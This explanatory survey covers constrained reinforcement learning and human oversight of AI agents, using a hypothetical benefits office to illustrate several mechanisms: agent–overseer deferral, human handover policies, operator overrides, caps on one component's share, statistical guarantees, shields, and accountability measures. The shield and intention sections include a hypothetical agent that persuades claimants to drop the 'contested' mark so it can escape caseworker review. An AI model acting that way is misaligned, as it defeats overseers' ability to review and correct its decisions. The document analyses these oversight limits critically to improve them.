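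The second experiment used 144 scenarios in which an assistant operates tools such as email or a smart lock, often with incomplete instructions. One copy of a language model with about 30 billion parameters learned to act as the agent, and another learned to oversee it. At risky steps in the test scenarios, the agent asked the overseer 99.4% of the time and the overseer checked 99.8% of the time. At safe steps, these rates fell to 3.9% and 2.7%. But the overseer was trained on the same reward as the agent, and a check at a risky step always led to a safe outcome in these scenarios, whereas human reviewers have other things to do and sometimes miss problems.

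Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, shows how two parties with the same goal can end up in the passive outcome. A warehouse robot proposes to grab an item from a high shelf. The grab is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if a bracket is about to fail. The robot can detect a failing bracket with its sensors, but its supervisor knows only that 30% of such shelves are hazardous. Her expected value for the grab is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, so she would approve it even if the robot asked. Asking reduces the payoff by 100. In this case the robot detects that the bracket is failing but expects her to approve anyway, so it grabs the item without asking, and the shelf collapses.

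The supervisor would stop the robot if she understood that it asks only when it has found a hazard. Tong calculates that this understanding would be worth 96 per proposal on average, even though the robot is unsure how much she cares about safety. So the right to overrule a machine may be worth little to someone who can't tell what its questions mean.

### Taking back control

Some work doesn't divide neatly into separate proposals. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, consider a long project that a person can hand to an AI system and later take back. They assume that mistakes come in clusters, so that the rate of new incidents at time t is

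λ(t) = μ + the sum over past incidents k of φ(t − tₖ),

where μ is a constant background rate and φ is the extra risk from an earlier incident, which fades with time. Checking the AI's work reduces this extra risk. While a person directs the project, she chooses how much to check, but her time costs money.

Some evidence suggests that mistakes cluster. Yan and colleagues labelled mistakes in 163 recorded sessions of coding agents, such as a failed attempt to read a file followed by a false claim about what was installed. On sessions held back for testing, a model that used the history of mistakes predicted new ones better than a model that didn't. They found the same in a second set of 950 agent runs. They describe these analyses as exploratory, and the test sessions in the first set contained only 52 mistakes.

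The experiments on control itself are simulations. When the AI started in control, the learned policy scored −93.6, compared with −98.1 for leaving the AI in control throughout. When the human started in control, the policy scored −94.7, compared with −96.0 for leaving her in control throughout. A version without the memory of past incidents scored −97.2 from the human start, so switching based on a poor estimate of the risk was worse than leaving the human in control.

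The next table shows the share of time a human was in control when the AI started. "Contagion" is the strength of φ, and "cost" is the fixed cost of human operation.

| Setting | Time under human control |
|---|---|
| Half the usual contagion | 0.9% |
| Usual contagion and cost | 46.4% |
| 1.5 times the usual contagion | 73.6% |
| 0.75 times the usual human cost | 76.0% |
| 1.25 times the usual human cost | 13.7% |

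It makes sense for human control to increase with risk, but in the model it also depends heavily on wages, because there is no minimum on human time. If supervisors became more expensive, human control could fall from three quarters of the time to a seventh without anyone deciding to weaken it. An organisation that requires human control would have to add a minimum.

The policy also controls only the rate of handovers, not when each one happens. At a rate of two per hour, the average wait is half an hour, and the human has about a 14% chance of waiting more than an hour. Yan and colleagues say that controlling the rate is no substitute for an emergency stop.

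Standing instructions also let a person keep some control without taking over. *Structured Authority Injection* (Tran, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives operators three types of override for language models that direct robots. A constraint might forbid new jobs for a robot with a low battery, a priority might put a medical emergency first, and a strategy might keep the robots in separate areas. When instructions conflict, constraints take precedence, followed by priorities and then strategies. The software rejects incomplete instructions and puts the valid ones at the top of every prompt so they can't get lost in a long conversation. The model can't add, change or delete them.

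This protects the instruction, but nothing forces the model to follow it. Tran and colleagues tested nine models in eight simulated scenarios. The overrides raised the share of completed tasks in 18 of the 71 reported comparisons, lowered it in 13 and made no difference in 40. When one task was in a sealed room that no robot could reach, four models improved and none got worse. When robots had to take turns in a narrow corridor, two improved and four got worse. In the baseline, the models received no operator instructions, so the experiment doesn't show whether typed overrides work better than the same instructions in ordinary sentences.

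Tran and colleagues also give two descriptions of how long a constraint lasts. In one passage, it lasts until the operator lifts it, but in the published procedure it also expires when the job is complete. An operator who relied on the first description could lose a constraint without knowing it.

### A cap on one component's share

People can approve only the options they are shown. *Towards Selection as Power* (2026) distinguishes authority over actions from the power to select, which includes leaving out acceptable options, ranking options and framing the reasons for each. If a component of the office's system drafts possible decisions and never includes "grant in full", the caseworker makes the final choice without that option.

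One response is to stop any single component from making most of the selections. *Selection as Power* (de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, 2026) tests this with seven simulated financial agents. In each of 250 rounds, the system picks one agent to do a task, and an evaluator that never errs gives +1 or −1. The system then becomes more or less likely to pick that agent again. After each update, the system projects its parameters onto a permitted set. The table gives the top agent's final share (its average probability of selection) at the higher of two learning rates.

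| Scenario | Without the constraint | With the constraint | Rounds in which the projection intervened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud detection | 1.000 | 0.942 | 0.4% |
| Payments monitoring | 0.985 | 0.950 | 18.8% |
| Business reporting | 0.442 | 0.442 | 0% |

De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz conclude that the constraint prevents one agent from taking over while the system still learns. In fraud detection, this is true only in the sense that one agent's probability of selection is 0.942 rather than 1. The other six agents together have less than a 6% chance. In business reporting, the constraint was slack, so it changed nothing.

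The cap is also unclear, because the paper lists a maximum concentration among its settings but gives no number for it. It does give a minimum exploration probability of 0.1. If each of the seven agents must keep at least a 10% chance of selection, the top agent can have at most 1 − 6 × 0.1 = 0.4, and all three results exceed that. If the system instead picks at random among all seven agents 10% of the time, the cap is 0.9 + 0.1/7, or about 0.914, which is still below 0.942 and 0.950. If the random pick is between only two shortlisted agents, the cap is 0.95, which would fit the results but would allow one agent to make 19 out of 20 decisions.

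In fraud detection, the constraint reduced the average reward only slightly, from 0.362 to 0.358. This is unsurprising because the projection intervened in only about one round in 250. A fixed ranking rule without learning had a higher average reward, 0.422, so the experiment gives little idea of how much a strict cap would reduce the reward.

Even a strict cap on each component's share of decisions may leave the important ones with a single component. Under a 40% cap, one model at the benefits office could decide all 30 contested claims and ten routine ones. Other models could decide the remaining 60, with no caseworker involved.

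### Whether reviewers use their authority

A referral rule controls only whether a claim reaches a person. The chance that a person changes the outcome in state s is

π(refer | s) × h(change | s),

where h is how often the reviewer departs from what the agent would have done. Reserving contested claims sets the first factor to 1 for those claims. If caseworkers approve whatever the agent recommends, the second factor is 0 and so is the product.

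Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, notes that clinicians may accept, modify, delay or ignore a model's recommendation, so patients' treatment follows the joint policy of the human and the machine. Two common failures can harm patients even when the model is accurate on its own. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice when one's own judgement or other evidence should have prevailed. Alert fatigue occurs when people see so many warnings that they stop paying attention to them. Zhao's review gives no rates for either, and the rates probably vary a lot between workplaces.

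Alert fatigue can be a reasonable response to unnecessary questions. The supervisor in Tong's example should stop the robot only if the chance of a hazard is above 34%. If the robot also asked about sturdy shelves, so that only one question in four concerned a real hazard, she would do better on average to approve every grab than to stop every one. Caseworkers could learn the same habit from a quota filled with routine claims, and would then be likely to approve the occasional claim that needed their attention. The extra workload would also tire them.

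A clinician who overrides good advice makes the joint policy worse, so a high override rate doesn't prove good oversight. A low rate is just as ambiguous. Suppose the agent recommends the wrong decision on six of the 30 contested claims. Careful caseworkers would overturn those six, and inattentive ones might overturn none. But careful caseworkers would also overturn none if the agent had made no mistakes. The office could distinguish inattentive review from an accurate agent by having a second caseworker decide a sample of claims without seeing the agent's recommendation.

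Zhao recommends that evaluations record how the system presents its advice, how people can override it, how long they take to respond and how the organisation handles escalation. Response time is especially useful for the office. Approving a contested claim in ten seconds uses much less than the 0.6 the office budgeted, so unless someone checks, the least attentive caseworkers will look the most productive.

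## Checking a limit from data and blocking violations in operation

The office has to check its agent as well as its caseworkers, because a policy that kept to a limit in training can break it in use. Suppose the shares of claims paid in groups A and B may differ by at most 0.05. In training, the gap was 0.01 on clear claims and 0.10 on doubtful ones. Three in ten claims in each group were doubtful, so the overall gap was 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.037. If half the claims in each group are doubtful next year, the same policy will have a gap of 0.055.

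A policy can exceed its limit even if conditions stay the same. Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach*, note that training algorithms typically guarantee only that a policy comes close to meeting its limits. Like Ding and colleagues, they remove the violation by training against a slightly stricter limit. They show that the number of samples needed grows with 1/ε², where ε is the shortfall in reward, so halving the shortfall takes four times as many samples. The best earlier method needed 1/ε⁵, so halving the shortfall took 32 times as many. The proof assumes a simulator that the algorithm can query for any state and action, which a benefits office does not have for its claimants. The guarantee also covers only the expected cost.

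*Reinforcement Learning of Markov Decision Processes with Peak Constraints* (Gattami, 2019) studies limits that must hold at every step. If the office knows which actions would break such a limit in each state, it can remove them from the agent's options and train as usual. Otherwise, some violations during learning are inevitable. Gattami's algorithm is therefore guaranteed only to eventually find the best policy that meets every limit at every step.

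| Guarantee | Example | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Expected | The policy's expected gap is at most 0.05 | A much larger gap in some months |
| High-probability | With 95% confidence, the policy's expected gap is at most 0.05 | The same, plus a 5% risk that the data misled the office |
| Per-step | No more than 200 claims ever wait for a caseworker | A breach caused by something the office's model left out |

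The expected guarantee looks stronger without the 95%, but it requires the true probabilities or a way to simulate them. An office with a limited number of closed files can get a high-probability guarantee at best. The 95% is how often the whole procedure of collecting data and choosing a policy would avoid a mistake, not the share of claimants whom the office treats fairly.

### Testing a policy before deployment

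*On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) shows that finding and fixing the cause of a policy's unfairness can be hard even in a simple problem. In its example, an employer predicts applicants' aptitude from the quality of their résumés by fitting a straight line to data on 1,000 past applicants. Half the applicants are in group A, with an average aptitude of 1, and half are in group B, with an average of −1. Résumé quality is aptitude plus random noise.

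With unlimited data, the line with the smallest squared error predicts an aptitude of two thirds of the résumé's quality. Its average prediction is 0.67 for group A, which is 0.33 too low, and −0.67 for group B, which is 0.33 too high. These errors arise because minimising squared error pulls predictions towards the overall average. The usual causes are absent, since the groups are the same size, the data are accurate and the line doesn't use group membership. A separate line for each group would solve the problem here, but only if the employer had enough data and knew which group each new applicant belonged to.

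The preprint proposes to test for the unwanted behaviour directly, whatever its cause. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, published the approach in *Science*. They call such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. The user defines the unacceptable behaviour and chooses δ, the highest acceptable probability of getting it. Let D be the data, a(D) the policy that the algorithm returns, and g the amount by which a policy exceeds the limit. The algorithm must satisfy

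Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), which applies the approach to language models, follows the usual steps:

1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Use one part to choose a candidate policy.
3. Use the other part to calculate an upper bound on g for the candidate, which holds with probability 1 − δ.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is zero or less. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found".

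The office needs two separate parts because the results of the policy that looks best on a set of files are partly due to luck on those files. "No Solution Found" may mean that there was too little data or that no policy could meet the requirement. In either case, the office has to keep its current procedure or relax the requirement openly.

### How much data certainty takes

Suppose the candidate's gap on the held-out claims is 0.02. The office can use Hoeffding's inequality to certify that the true gap is at most 0.05. For n independent outcomes between 0 and 1, the probability that their average differs from its expected value by t or more is at most 2 exp(−2nt²).

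The office can afford a total error of 0.03, or 0.015 for each group. The two groups' error probabilities must add up to no more than 5%, so

4 exp(−2n × 0.015²) ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 80 / (2 × 0.015²) ≈ 9,700.

That is 9,700 claims from each group. If group B makes up a fifth of claimants, the office needs almost 49,000 held-out claims in total, besides those it used to choose the candidate.

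| Observed gap | Confidence | Claims needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 95% | 9,700 |
| 0.02 | 99% | 13,300 |
| 0.03 | 95% | 21,900 |
| 0.04 | 95% | 87,600 |

Raising the confidence level takes relatively little extra data, but certifying a policy close to the limit takes a lot. The office therefore has a reason to choose a candidate policy well within the limit, even if another earns slightly more.

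Applying Hoeffding's inequality to the difference between the groups, instead of to each group separately, reduces the requirement in the first row to about 4,100 claims per group. The normal approximation would reduce it to about 2,100, but would no longer strictly guarantee 95% confidence. Many small groups remain a problem under any method. Estimating a rate to within 0.015 for each of 1,024 combinations of attributes, with 95% confidence in all of them at once, would take about 24 million claims in total when applying the inequality to each group separately.

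These calculations also assume that the outcomes are independent and reflect what the candidate would do. The office can run the candidate on old files to see which claims it would pay, but its effect on appeals or on the queue is harder to estimate because the old policy made the decisions in those files. The office can try to correct for this by reweighting the data. If the candidate is twice as likely as the old policy to take some action, the results of that action count double. These weights multiply, so over ten such actions the weight can reach 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The number of cases required by Hoeffding's inequality grows with the square of the range, so the office could need about a million times as many cases. If the old policy never took the action at all, the data contain no results to reweight. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, warns that using a guarantee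 when its assumptions don't hold can harm people, and recommends abstaining when the data cover a policy's behaviour poorly.

### Experiments on grades and insulin

UMass' *AI Safety* describes an experiment with data on 43,303 university students. Three standard algorithms used entrance exam scores to predict students' grades in their first three semesters. On a four-point scale, the average error differed between men and women by about 0.3 points, to the women's disadvantage. Two versions of a Seldonian algorithm had to keep this difference within 0.05 with 95% confidence. Both succeeded, and neither ever returned "No Solution Found". The limit applied only to errors, so the algorithms could still predict higher average grades for one sex.

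In another experiment, the algorithm predicted whether a student's grade average would be above 3.0, under each of five common definitions of fairness. Every competing algorithm was very unfair under at least one of them. Users could also enter their own definition as a formula, for example that the false negative rates for men and women may differ by at most 0.1.

The grade experiments involved single predictions, but the medical application used reinforcement learning. An insulin pump calculates how much insulin a person with type 1 diabetes should receive before a meal. Too much can cause dangerously low blood sugar, or hypoglycaemia. A medical researcher can label the old blood sugar records where this happened, even though they can't know which settings would cause it in a particular patient. The algorithm then guarantees, with high probability, that it won't adjust the pump in a way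 that makes hypoglycaemia more frequent. Thomas and colleagues report that, in their experiments, Seldonian algorithms avoided the dangerous behaviour that standard algorithms caused.

This guarantee is relative to the current settings, which may be poor. For example, a benefits office with a gap of 0.3 could keep that gap indefinitely if it promised only not to widen it.

### What the certificate covers

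The guarantee fails if the office keeps submitting new candidates until one passes. Suppose it tries twenty policies that all break the limit, each on fresh data and each with a 5% chance of passing by mistake. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The office could divide the 5% among the twenty tests, but it would then need about 16,400 claims per group for each one instead of 9,700. An outsider who sees only the successful test can't tell how many failures came before it.

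A certificate may also cover the training data rather than the policy's behaviour. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) certifies the make-up of a training set and stresses that this doesn't limit what a policy trained on it will do.

*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes a Seldonian method from 2022 whose guarantee stays valid when the make-up of the population changes. With this method, the office would have to test its policy on the mix in which half of the claims are doubtful, and the policy would fail. The paper also notes that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the policy it returns but can't regulate one that someone else has already trained. This matters for an office that buys its agent from a supplier.

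### When the cost function is learned

All these tests assume that the office measures the right thing. Suppose it counts a refusal as wrong only if the claimant wins an appeal. It wrongly refuses 5% of valid claims in group A, and half of those claimants win an appeal. In group B it wrongly refuses 10%, but only a quarter win an appeal. The measured rate is 2.5% in both groups, so the measured gap is zero even though the true gap is five percentage points, and collecting more data would not correct the error.

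An algorithm can also infer the cost and the limit from people's judgements. *TRACES* (Low and Kumar, 2025) learns both from labels that mark whole runs as safe or unsafe. Its simpler method estimates a cost for each step and a limit on the total. The labels don't fully determine these numbers, because adding the same amount to the limit and to every run's total doesn't change which runs are within the limit.

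Their main method, TraCeS, estimates the probability that a run is safe after each step. If the estimate is 0.9 after two steps and 0.45 after the third, the third step gets a factor of 0.5 and therefore most of the blame. The logarithms of these factors add up over a run, so they can replace the costs in an ordinary CMDP, and PPO-Lagrangian can train the policy. The table shows the true cost of the trained policies on some of the simulated robots. The true limit was 25.

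| Task | True cost and limit known | Both learned, simpler method | Both learned, TraCeS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 29.1 | 284.2 | 17.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 2.1 | 99.7 | 22.4 |
| CarCircle2 | 28.3 | 44.0 | 11.9 |
| Ant | 14.4 | 20.3 | 19.5 |

On the hopper, the simpler method exceeded the true limit by a factor of more than eleven. Training with the true cost also ended above the limit on two of these four tasks. Averaged over eight training runs, TraCeS stayed below the limit on all twelve tasks in the study, but the spread on some tasks suggests that individual runs exceeded it.

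The labels came from a script that applied the true limit, so they contained none of the mistakes and disagreements expected from people. TraCeS also used several thousand labelled runs per task. If each run were a month of the office's work, 4,000 runs would take more than 300 years. TraCeS further assumes that an unsafe run can never become safe again. That is reasonable for collisions but not for a group gap, because paying a claim from group B can offset earlier payments to group A.

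*Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025) presents a method for learning constraints from good and bad examples in text. The agent crosses a grid of 25 rooms, described in sentences, and has to avoid a dangerous one. Partway through training, a second room becomes dangerous. Violations per attempt then rise from 0.83 to 1.52, even though the agent receives new examples reflecting the change. Without any constraint, they rise from 1.76 to 2.59.

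This agent learned its constraint as a table of numbers, one for each room and direction, so nobody could read it as a sentence and dispute it. The experiment also subtracted the learned cost from the reward at a fixed weight of 0.5, so it tested a penalty rather than a limit.

A version that used a small language model had no violations, but it reached the goal safely in only 20% of attempts. An agent that never leaves the first room also has no violations, so zero violations means little without the success rate. With a hand-written rule, the same language model succeeded in 90% of attempts and had few violations. Chua and colleagues acknowledge that biases or omissions in the examples can carry over into the constraint.

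### How a shield works

A test before deployment can only accept or reject a whole policy, whereas a shield checks every action while the policy runs. A shield can also work with a policy that someone else trained. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) develops shields for both safety and fairness.

Suppose the office's rule is that no more than 200 claims may wait for a caseworker at any time. The agent can ask claimants for missing documents, and each reply puts a claim in the caseworkers' queue the next day. The shield needs a model of the office to look ahead. In this example, the model assumes that only replies and appeals add to the queue, that at most 20 appeals arrive each day, and that the caseworkers clear at least 20 claims a day.

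With 190 claims waiting, the agent proposes to ask 15 claimants for documents. This doesn't break the 200-claim limit today, but if everyone replies, 205 claims could be waiting tomorrow, when it would be too late to prevent it. A state is safe only if the claims waiting and the replies still to come add up to 200 or less. In more complicated problems, a program finds the safe states by working backwards. It marks the forbidden states, then marks every state from which the agent might be unable to avoid a marked one, and repeats the second step until it finds no more.

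The shield lets ten of the requests through and replaces the other five with a fallback action, in this case holding the claim until the next day. Holding a claim never lengthens the caseworkers' queue, so the fallback never breaks the rule. But it makes five people wait, possibly for several days, and the rule doesn't limit that.

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model. If 60 appeals arrive in one day after a postal strike, more than the model allows for, the queue can exceed 200 even though the shield worked correctly. If the queue figures are a day old, the shield also has to allow for every state that the office might be in by now. Cano Córdoba extends shields to delayed observations, and uses shields in driving simulators to prevent collisions with other road users.

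A shield that plans for the worst case can block almost every action, so some shields block an action only if the probability of a violation is too high. Small risks still add up, as with the cap on overfull weeks. If each of 250 independent working days has a 1% risk of being overfull, the chance of at least one overfull day is 92%.

### Keeping a group gap within bounds

A safety shield can check for forbidden states, but no single payment or refusal creates a gap between groups. Cano Córdoba's fairness shields therefore consider a whole run of decisions and ensure that the gap is within the limit at the end, while interfering as little as possible overall.

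Suppose the run has ten claims, five from each group, and the limit on the gap is 0.2. After eight claims, the office has paid three of four from group A and two of four from group B. The ninth claim is from group A, and the agent proposes to pay it. The tenth will be from group B. Overriding the agent carries a penalty of 1.

If the shield lets the payment stand, A ends at 80%, so B has to reach 60% and the shield must make sure that the office pays the last claim. If there is a 40% chance that the agent will want to refuse it, the expected cost is 0.4. If the shield refuses the A claim instead, at a cost of 1, both possible decisions on the last claim keep the gap within 0.2. Letting the payment stand is cheaper. The general calculation works backwards from the end of the run:

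V(h) = E[ min over y of ( c(y) + V(h,y) ) ].

h is the record so far, y is the decision, and c(y) is zero if y is the agent's proposal and the cost of an override otherwise. The average is over the next claim and the agent's proposal. At the end of the run, V is zero if the gap is within the limit and infinite if it isn't, so the shield never allows a breach it can avoid. The record only needs to contain the numbers of paid and refused claims in each group. For runs of up to 100 claims, there are about 4.6 million possible records, which a computer can handle easily.

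The office has to supply each claimant's group, the length of the run, the penalty for overrides and an estimate of what the agent is likely to propose. A poor estimate increases the total penalty, but the limit still holds as long as the shield allows for every possible sequence of claims.

A shield that allows for every possible sequence of claimants can be very restrictive. Suppose the limit is 0.05 and the only claimant from B might arrive last. B's payment rate will then be either 0 or 100%, so the shield has to keep A's rate below 5% or above 95% through the end of the run. The office could avoid this by applying the limit only when both groups are large enough, but that would leave very small groups unprotected.

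Cano Córdoba tested fairness shields on four datasets, including COMPAS, and describes them as efficiently balancing fairness with minimal interference. But the lowest-cost intervention may be hard to defend. If overriding the agent on the last claim cost 3 instead of 1, the expected cost of waiting would be 1.2, so the shield would refuse the A claimant now. Her claim was good enough for the agent to pay, but she would lose the money because of decisions about other people. The office could forbid overrides that turn a payment into a refusal, but the shield would then have fewer ways to meet the limit.

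The thesis also covers repeated runs, and warns that restarting the same shield for each period may not keep the accumulated record fair. Two weeks that each have no gap can produce a combined record with one if both the payment rate and the mix of claimants change between them, just as two branches without a gap can have one when combined.

### Adjusting a policy after training

A gentler alternative is to change how likely the agent is to take each action. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, do this without retraining the policy. They train a separate network to estimate Q, the effect of each action on a welfare function that gives the most weight to whoever is worst off. The new probability of an action is proportional to

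π(a|s) × exp(Q/β),

where a smaller β allows larger changes. Like the agents with memory described earlier, this network takes into account what each person has received so far.

Suppose the original policy gives the next item to Alice with probability 80% and to Bob with probability 20%. If Q is 1 higher for Bob and β is 0.5, the ratio of his probability to hers is multiplied by about 7.4, and his probability rises to 65%. But if the original policy chose Bob only once in 10,000 times, the same adjustment would raise his probability to 0.07%. An action the original policy never takes still has zero probability after the adjustment.

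This may explain the results of one of their experiments, in which an agent harvests four crops and fairness means a balanced harvest. The table shows the average reward from the crop with the lowest reward for three standard training algorithms. Total rewards ranged from about 480 to 800.

| Algorithm | No fairness rule | Adjusted afterwards | Trained for fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.01 | 0.03 | 52.12 |
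| A2C | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| DQN | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.05 |

The adjustment left the worst-off crop with almost nothing. Training for fairness worked much better with PPO, although it reduced the total reward from 700 to 483. It failed with the other two algorithms. The adjustment did better in a simulation of two endangered species, sea otters and the abalones they eat. There, the adjusted policies produced the most balanced populations and the highest minimum.

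The method needs access to the policy's action probabilities, a record of what each person receives and some trial runs for training the network. It does not guarantee a limit on any gap. Siddique and colleagues prove that welfare is at least the total reward times the smallest weight in the welfare function, but a policy that gives everything to one person also meets that minimum. They also derive a bound on the improvement, but it holds only for small changes to the policy. If the office must promise a gap of at most 0.05, it would still need to test the adjusted policy or add a shield.

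### Explanations and authority behind a shield

A shield can check that a reason was recorded, but not that it is the real one. A fairness shield can even make a good explanation false. If the agent is a small decision tree and the shield overrides some of its decisions, the tree no longer explains the outcomes in those cases. The A claimant who lost her payment would follow the tree to a leaf marked "pay". A correct explanation would have to include the shield, the other claims in the run and the costs that someone assigned to overrides.

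For human authority, a shield can hold an action until a caseworker approves it. This works only for actions that the shield can detect. Suppose it blocks the agent from deciding any claim that the claimant has marked as contested. An agent that gains from deciding alone could still persuade claimants to remove the mark, and the shield would then allow it to decide their claims. The shield restricts the agent's actions but not its incentive to avoid review, so it offers less than Soares and colleagues ask of a corrigible agent.

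One rule can also forbid the action that another requires. Suppose contested claims must go to a caseworker, but the caseworker queue is already at its limit of 200. The agent can't decide or refer the next contested claim, so it can only hold it, and a legal deadline for decisions would rule that out too. Separate shields might each enforce one of these three rules correctly and together leave the agent no permitted action.

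The hardest conflict is between a shield and a person. Suppose a caseworker decides to refuse the last claim in the run, but the claim must be paid to keep the gap within the fairness shield's limit of 0.2. If the shield can override her, she no longer has the final say she was supposed to have, but if she can override the shield, the limit holds only as long as she agrees with it.

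## Accountability as a record, a measure of responsibility and a power to intervene

Suppose the fairness shield overrides the caseworker and pays the last claim. If an auditor later asks why, the file may name the caseworker even though she didn't make the decision. The manager who set the limit of 0.2 would be a better person to ask, but that helps only if the auditor has the right to ask and the manager has to answer.

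*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) adopts the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of *accountability* as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has an enforceable obligation to explain and justify its conduct, and the forum can question it, judge it and possibly sanction it. According to *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021), the actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum can be anything from one person to the general public. For the benefits office, the forum might be an appeals tribunal. According to *LAAF* (2026), the relation holds only when five elements are present: an actor, a forum, standards, a process and implications for the actor. A tribunal that could read every file but change nothing would not meet this definition, because its review would have no implications for the office.

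Definitions of accountability differ in what they require of the office. Bovens expects the actor to inform the forum regularly, so a monthly report might satisfy his definition. Another political scientist, Lindberg, lets the forum demand an account at any time, which requires the office to keep every file ready for inspection. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) adds that Lindberg's sanctions include taking back the power that the forum had delegated.

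### What a constraint can require

A CMDP can encode parts of this relation. The office can attach a cost of 1 to any decision without a complete log entry, set the limit at zero and use a shield to block violations. It can do the same for the other two requirements in the table.

| Requirement | As a constraint | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Complete record | No decision without a full log entry | Whether the forum can obtain and understand the log |
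| Named decision-maker | No decision without a responsible person's name | Whether that person could have decided otherwise |
| Time to appeal | No refused claim closed within 30 days | Whether anyone independent hears the appeal |

Judgement and sanctions have no row because the forum carries them out. Two towns' offices could run the same policy and keep the same logs, while a tribunal in one town can reverse refusals and fine the office, and nobody reads appeals in the other. Only the first office is accountable. Training a policy cannot create a tribunal, although a CMDP could include one as part of the environment, for example as a probability that it reverses a refusal.

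*Accountability Capture* (2025) explains that, on Bovens's model, records support accountability when they help the actor give an account to a forum. Even a complete log would therefore be of little use to a tribunal if it contained only unlabelled numbers.

### Measuring whether an agent acted as if it intended harm

A forum may also want to know whether a harmful outcome was an accident or something the agent worked towards. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to measure this from the agent's policy. The paper suggests that manufacturers should plausibly face a higher standard if their agents harm people intentionally than if the harm is negligent or accidental.

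For a given state and outcome, their method calculates three probabilities. P_max is the chance of the outcome under the policy that tries hardest to bring it about, P_min is the chance under the policy that tries hardest to avoid it, and P_π is the chance under the agent's own policy. Two measures follow:

agency σ = P_max − P_min,

intention quotient ρ = (P_π − P_min) / (P_max − P_min).

Agency is how much the agent could have affected the outcome. The quotient is 1 if the agent did everything it could to bring the outcome about and 0 if it did everything it could to avoid it.

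Take the benefits agent that might persuade claimants to remove the "contested" mark from their claims. Before its first letter, the agent could make removal as likely as 65% or as unlikely as 5%, and under its own policy the chance is 50%. Its agency is 0.60 and its quotient is 0.45/0.60 = 0.75. By the second letter, most claimants have made up their minds. The range is now only 10% to 20%, and the agent's policy gives 11%, so its agency is 0.10 and its quotient is also 0.10. To combine the two letters, the method weights each quotient by its agency:

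(0.60 × 0.75 + 0.10 × 0.10) / (0.60 + 0.10) ≈ 0.66.

An unweighted average would be about 0.43, which gives too much credit for restraint when it hardly mattered.

When the average agency is at least 0.5, Cano Córdoba and colleagues count a quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence of intention and one of at most 0.25 as evidence against it. The two letters have an average agency of 0.35, which is too low for the quotient to count as evidence either way. In such cases, the method examines counterfactual scenarios, which are variations on what happened.

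In their example, a simulated car hits a pedestrian near a crosswalk on a slippery road, where a parked truck blocks the view. They compare the car's policy only with policies that keep moving when no pedestrian is within 15 metres, because absurdly cautious policies would lower P_min and make every ordinary driver look more intent on a collision. For the crash alone, the quotient was 0.73 but the agency was only 0.18, because by then the car could do little to change the outcome. They then varied the slipperiness, the pedestrian's caution and the truck's presence. With 20 variations added, the quotient averaged 0.84 and the agency 0.50 over five repetitions, enough for a finding of intention.

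They also compared three drivers in the same scene:

| Driver | Scenarios examined | Quotient | Agency | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits the pedestrian if it can | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Evidence of intention |
| Ignores the pedestrian | 100 (the maximum) | 0.53 | 0.64 | None |
| Cautious | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Evidence against intention |

(The published formula counts a collision when the two are within 5 metres of each other in either direction, which would include a pedestrian far down the road. It presumably should require both.)

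The measure sorted the drivers correctly, but this was an easy test. Cano Córdoba explains in the later thesis that the crash and the drivers were made by hand to illustrate the method, and that a proper validation would compare the results with people's judgements. He also calls the thresholds "reasonable arbitrary choices". With an upper threshold of 0.5, the driver that merely ignored the pedestrian would have counted as intending to hit her.

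The method needs an accurate model of the environment, and it doesn't account for what the agent believed. Cano Córdoba gives the example of a car that misreads speed limits of 30 as 80. The method would find evidence that the car was speeding intentionally in slow zones, although it was trying to obey the signs. Cano Córdoba replies that other road users face the same danger either way. That reply is reasonable if the question is whether to take the car off the road. But a forum deciding whom to sanction would want to know whether an engineer had built a faulty camera or a manager had rewarded speeding.

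Responsibility can also be spread so widely that nobody counts as responsible under the measure. Cano Córdoba and colleagues leave open the problem of what they call responsibility voids, in which a group should answer for an outcome that no member intended. At the office, one team might train the agent, another set the shield's limit and a third cut the number of caseworkers, together causing refusals that none of them wanted.

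### The Social Responsibility Stack

In *The Social Responsibility Stack*, Basir (2025) tries to connect measurement to intervention. He proposes six layers, from turning values into constraints, through safeguards and monitoring, to a governance board with the final say. After deployment, the system tracks four signals. The thresholds below are illustrative.

| Signal | What it measures | Threshold |
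|---|---|---|
| Fairness drift | How far predictions for a group have moved from a baseline | At most 0.05 |
| Autonomy preservation | 1 minus the share of "automation-only" decisions | At least 0.80 |
| Cognitive burden | A weighted sum of terms for switching, explanations and a workload questionnaire | No higher than the baseline |
| Explanation clarity | Users' average score | At least 4 out of 5 |

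Fairness drift measures change rather than unfairness, so the office can keep the gap it started with without raising the drift. If the office closes the gap by paying more claims from group B, the drift rises and may set off an alarm. Basir's design also allows direct limits on the gap in error rates, and the office would need one of those too.

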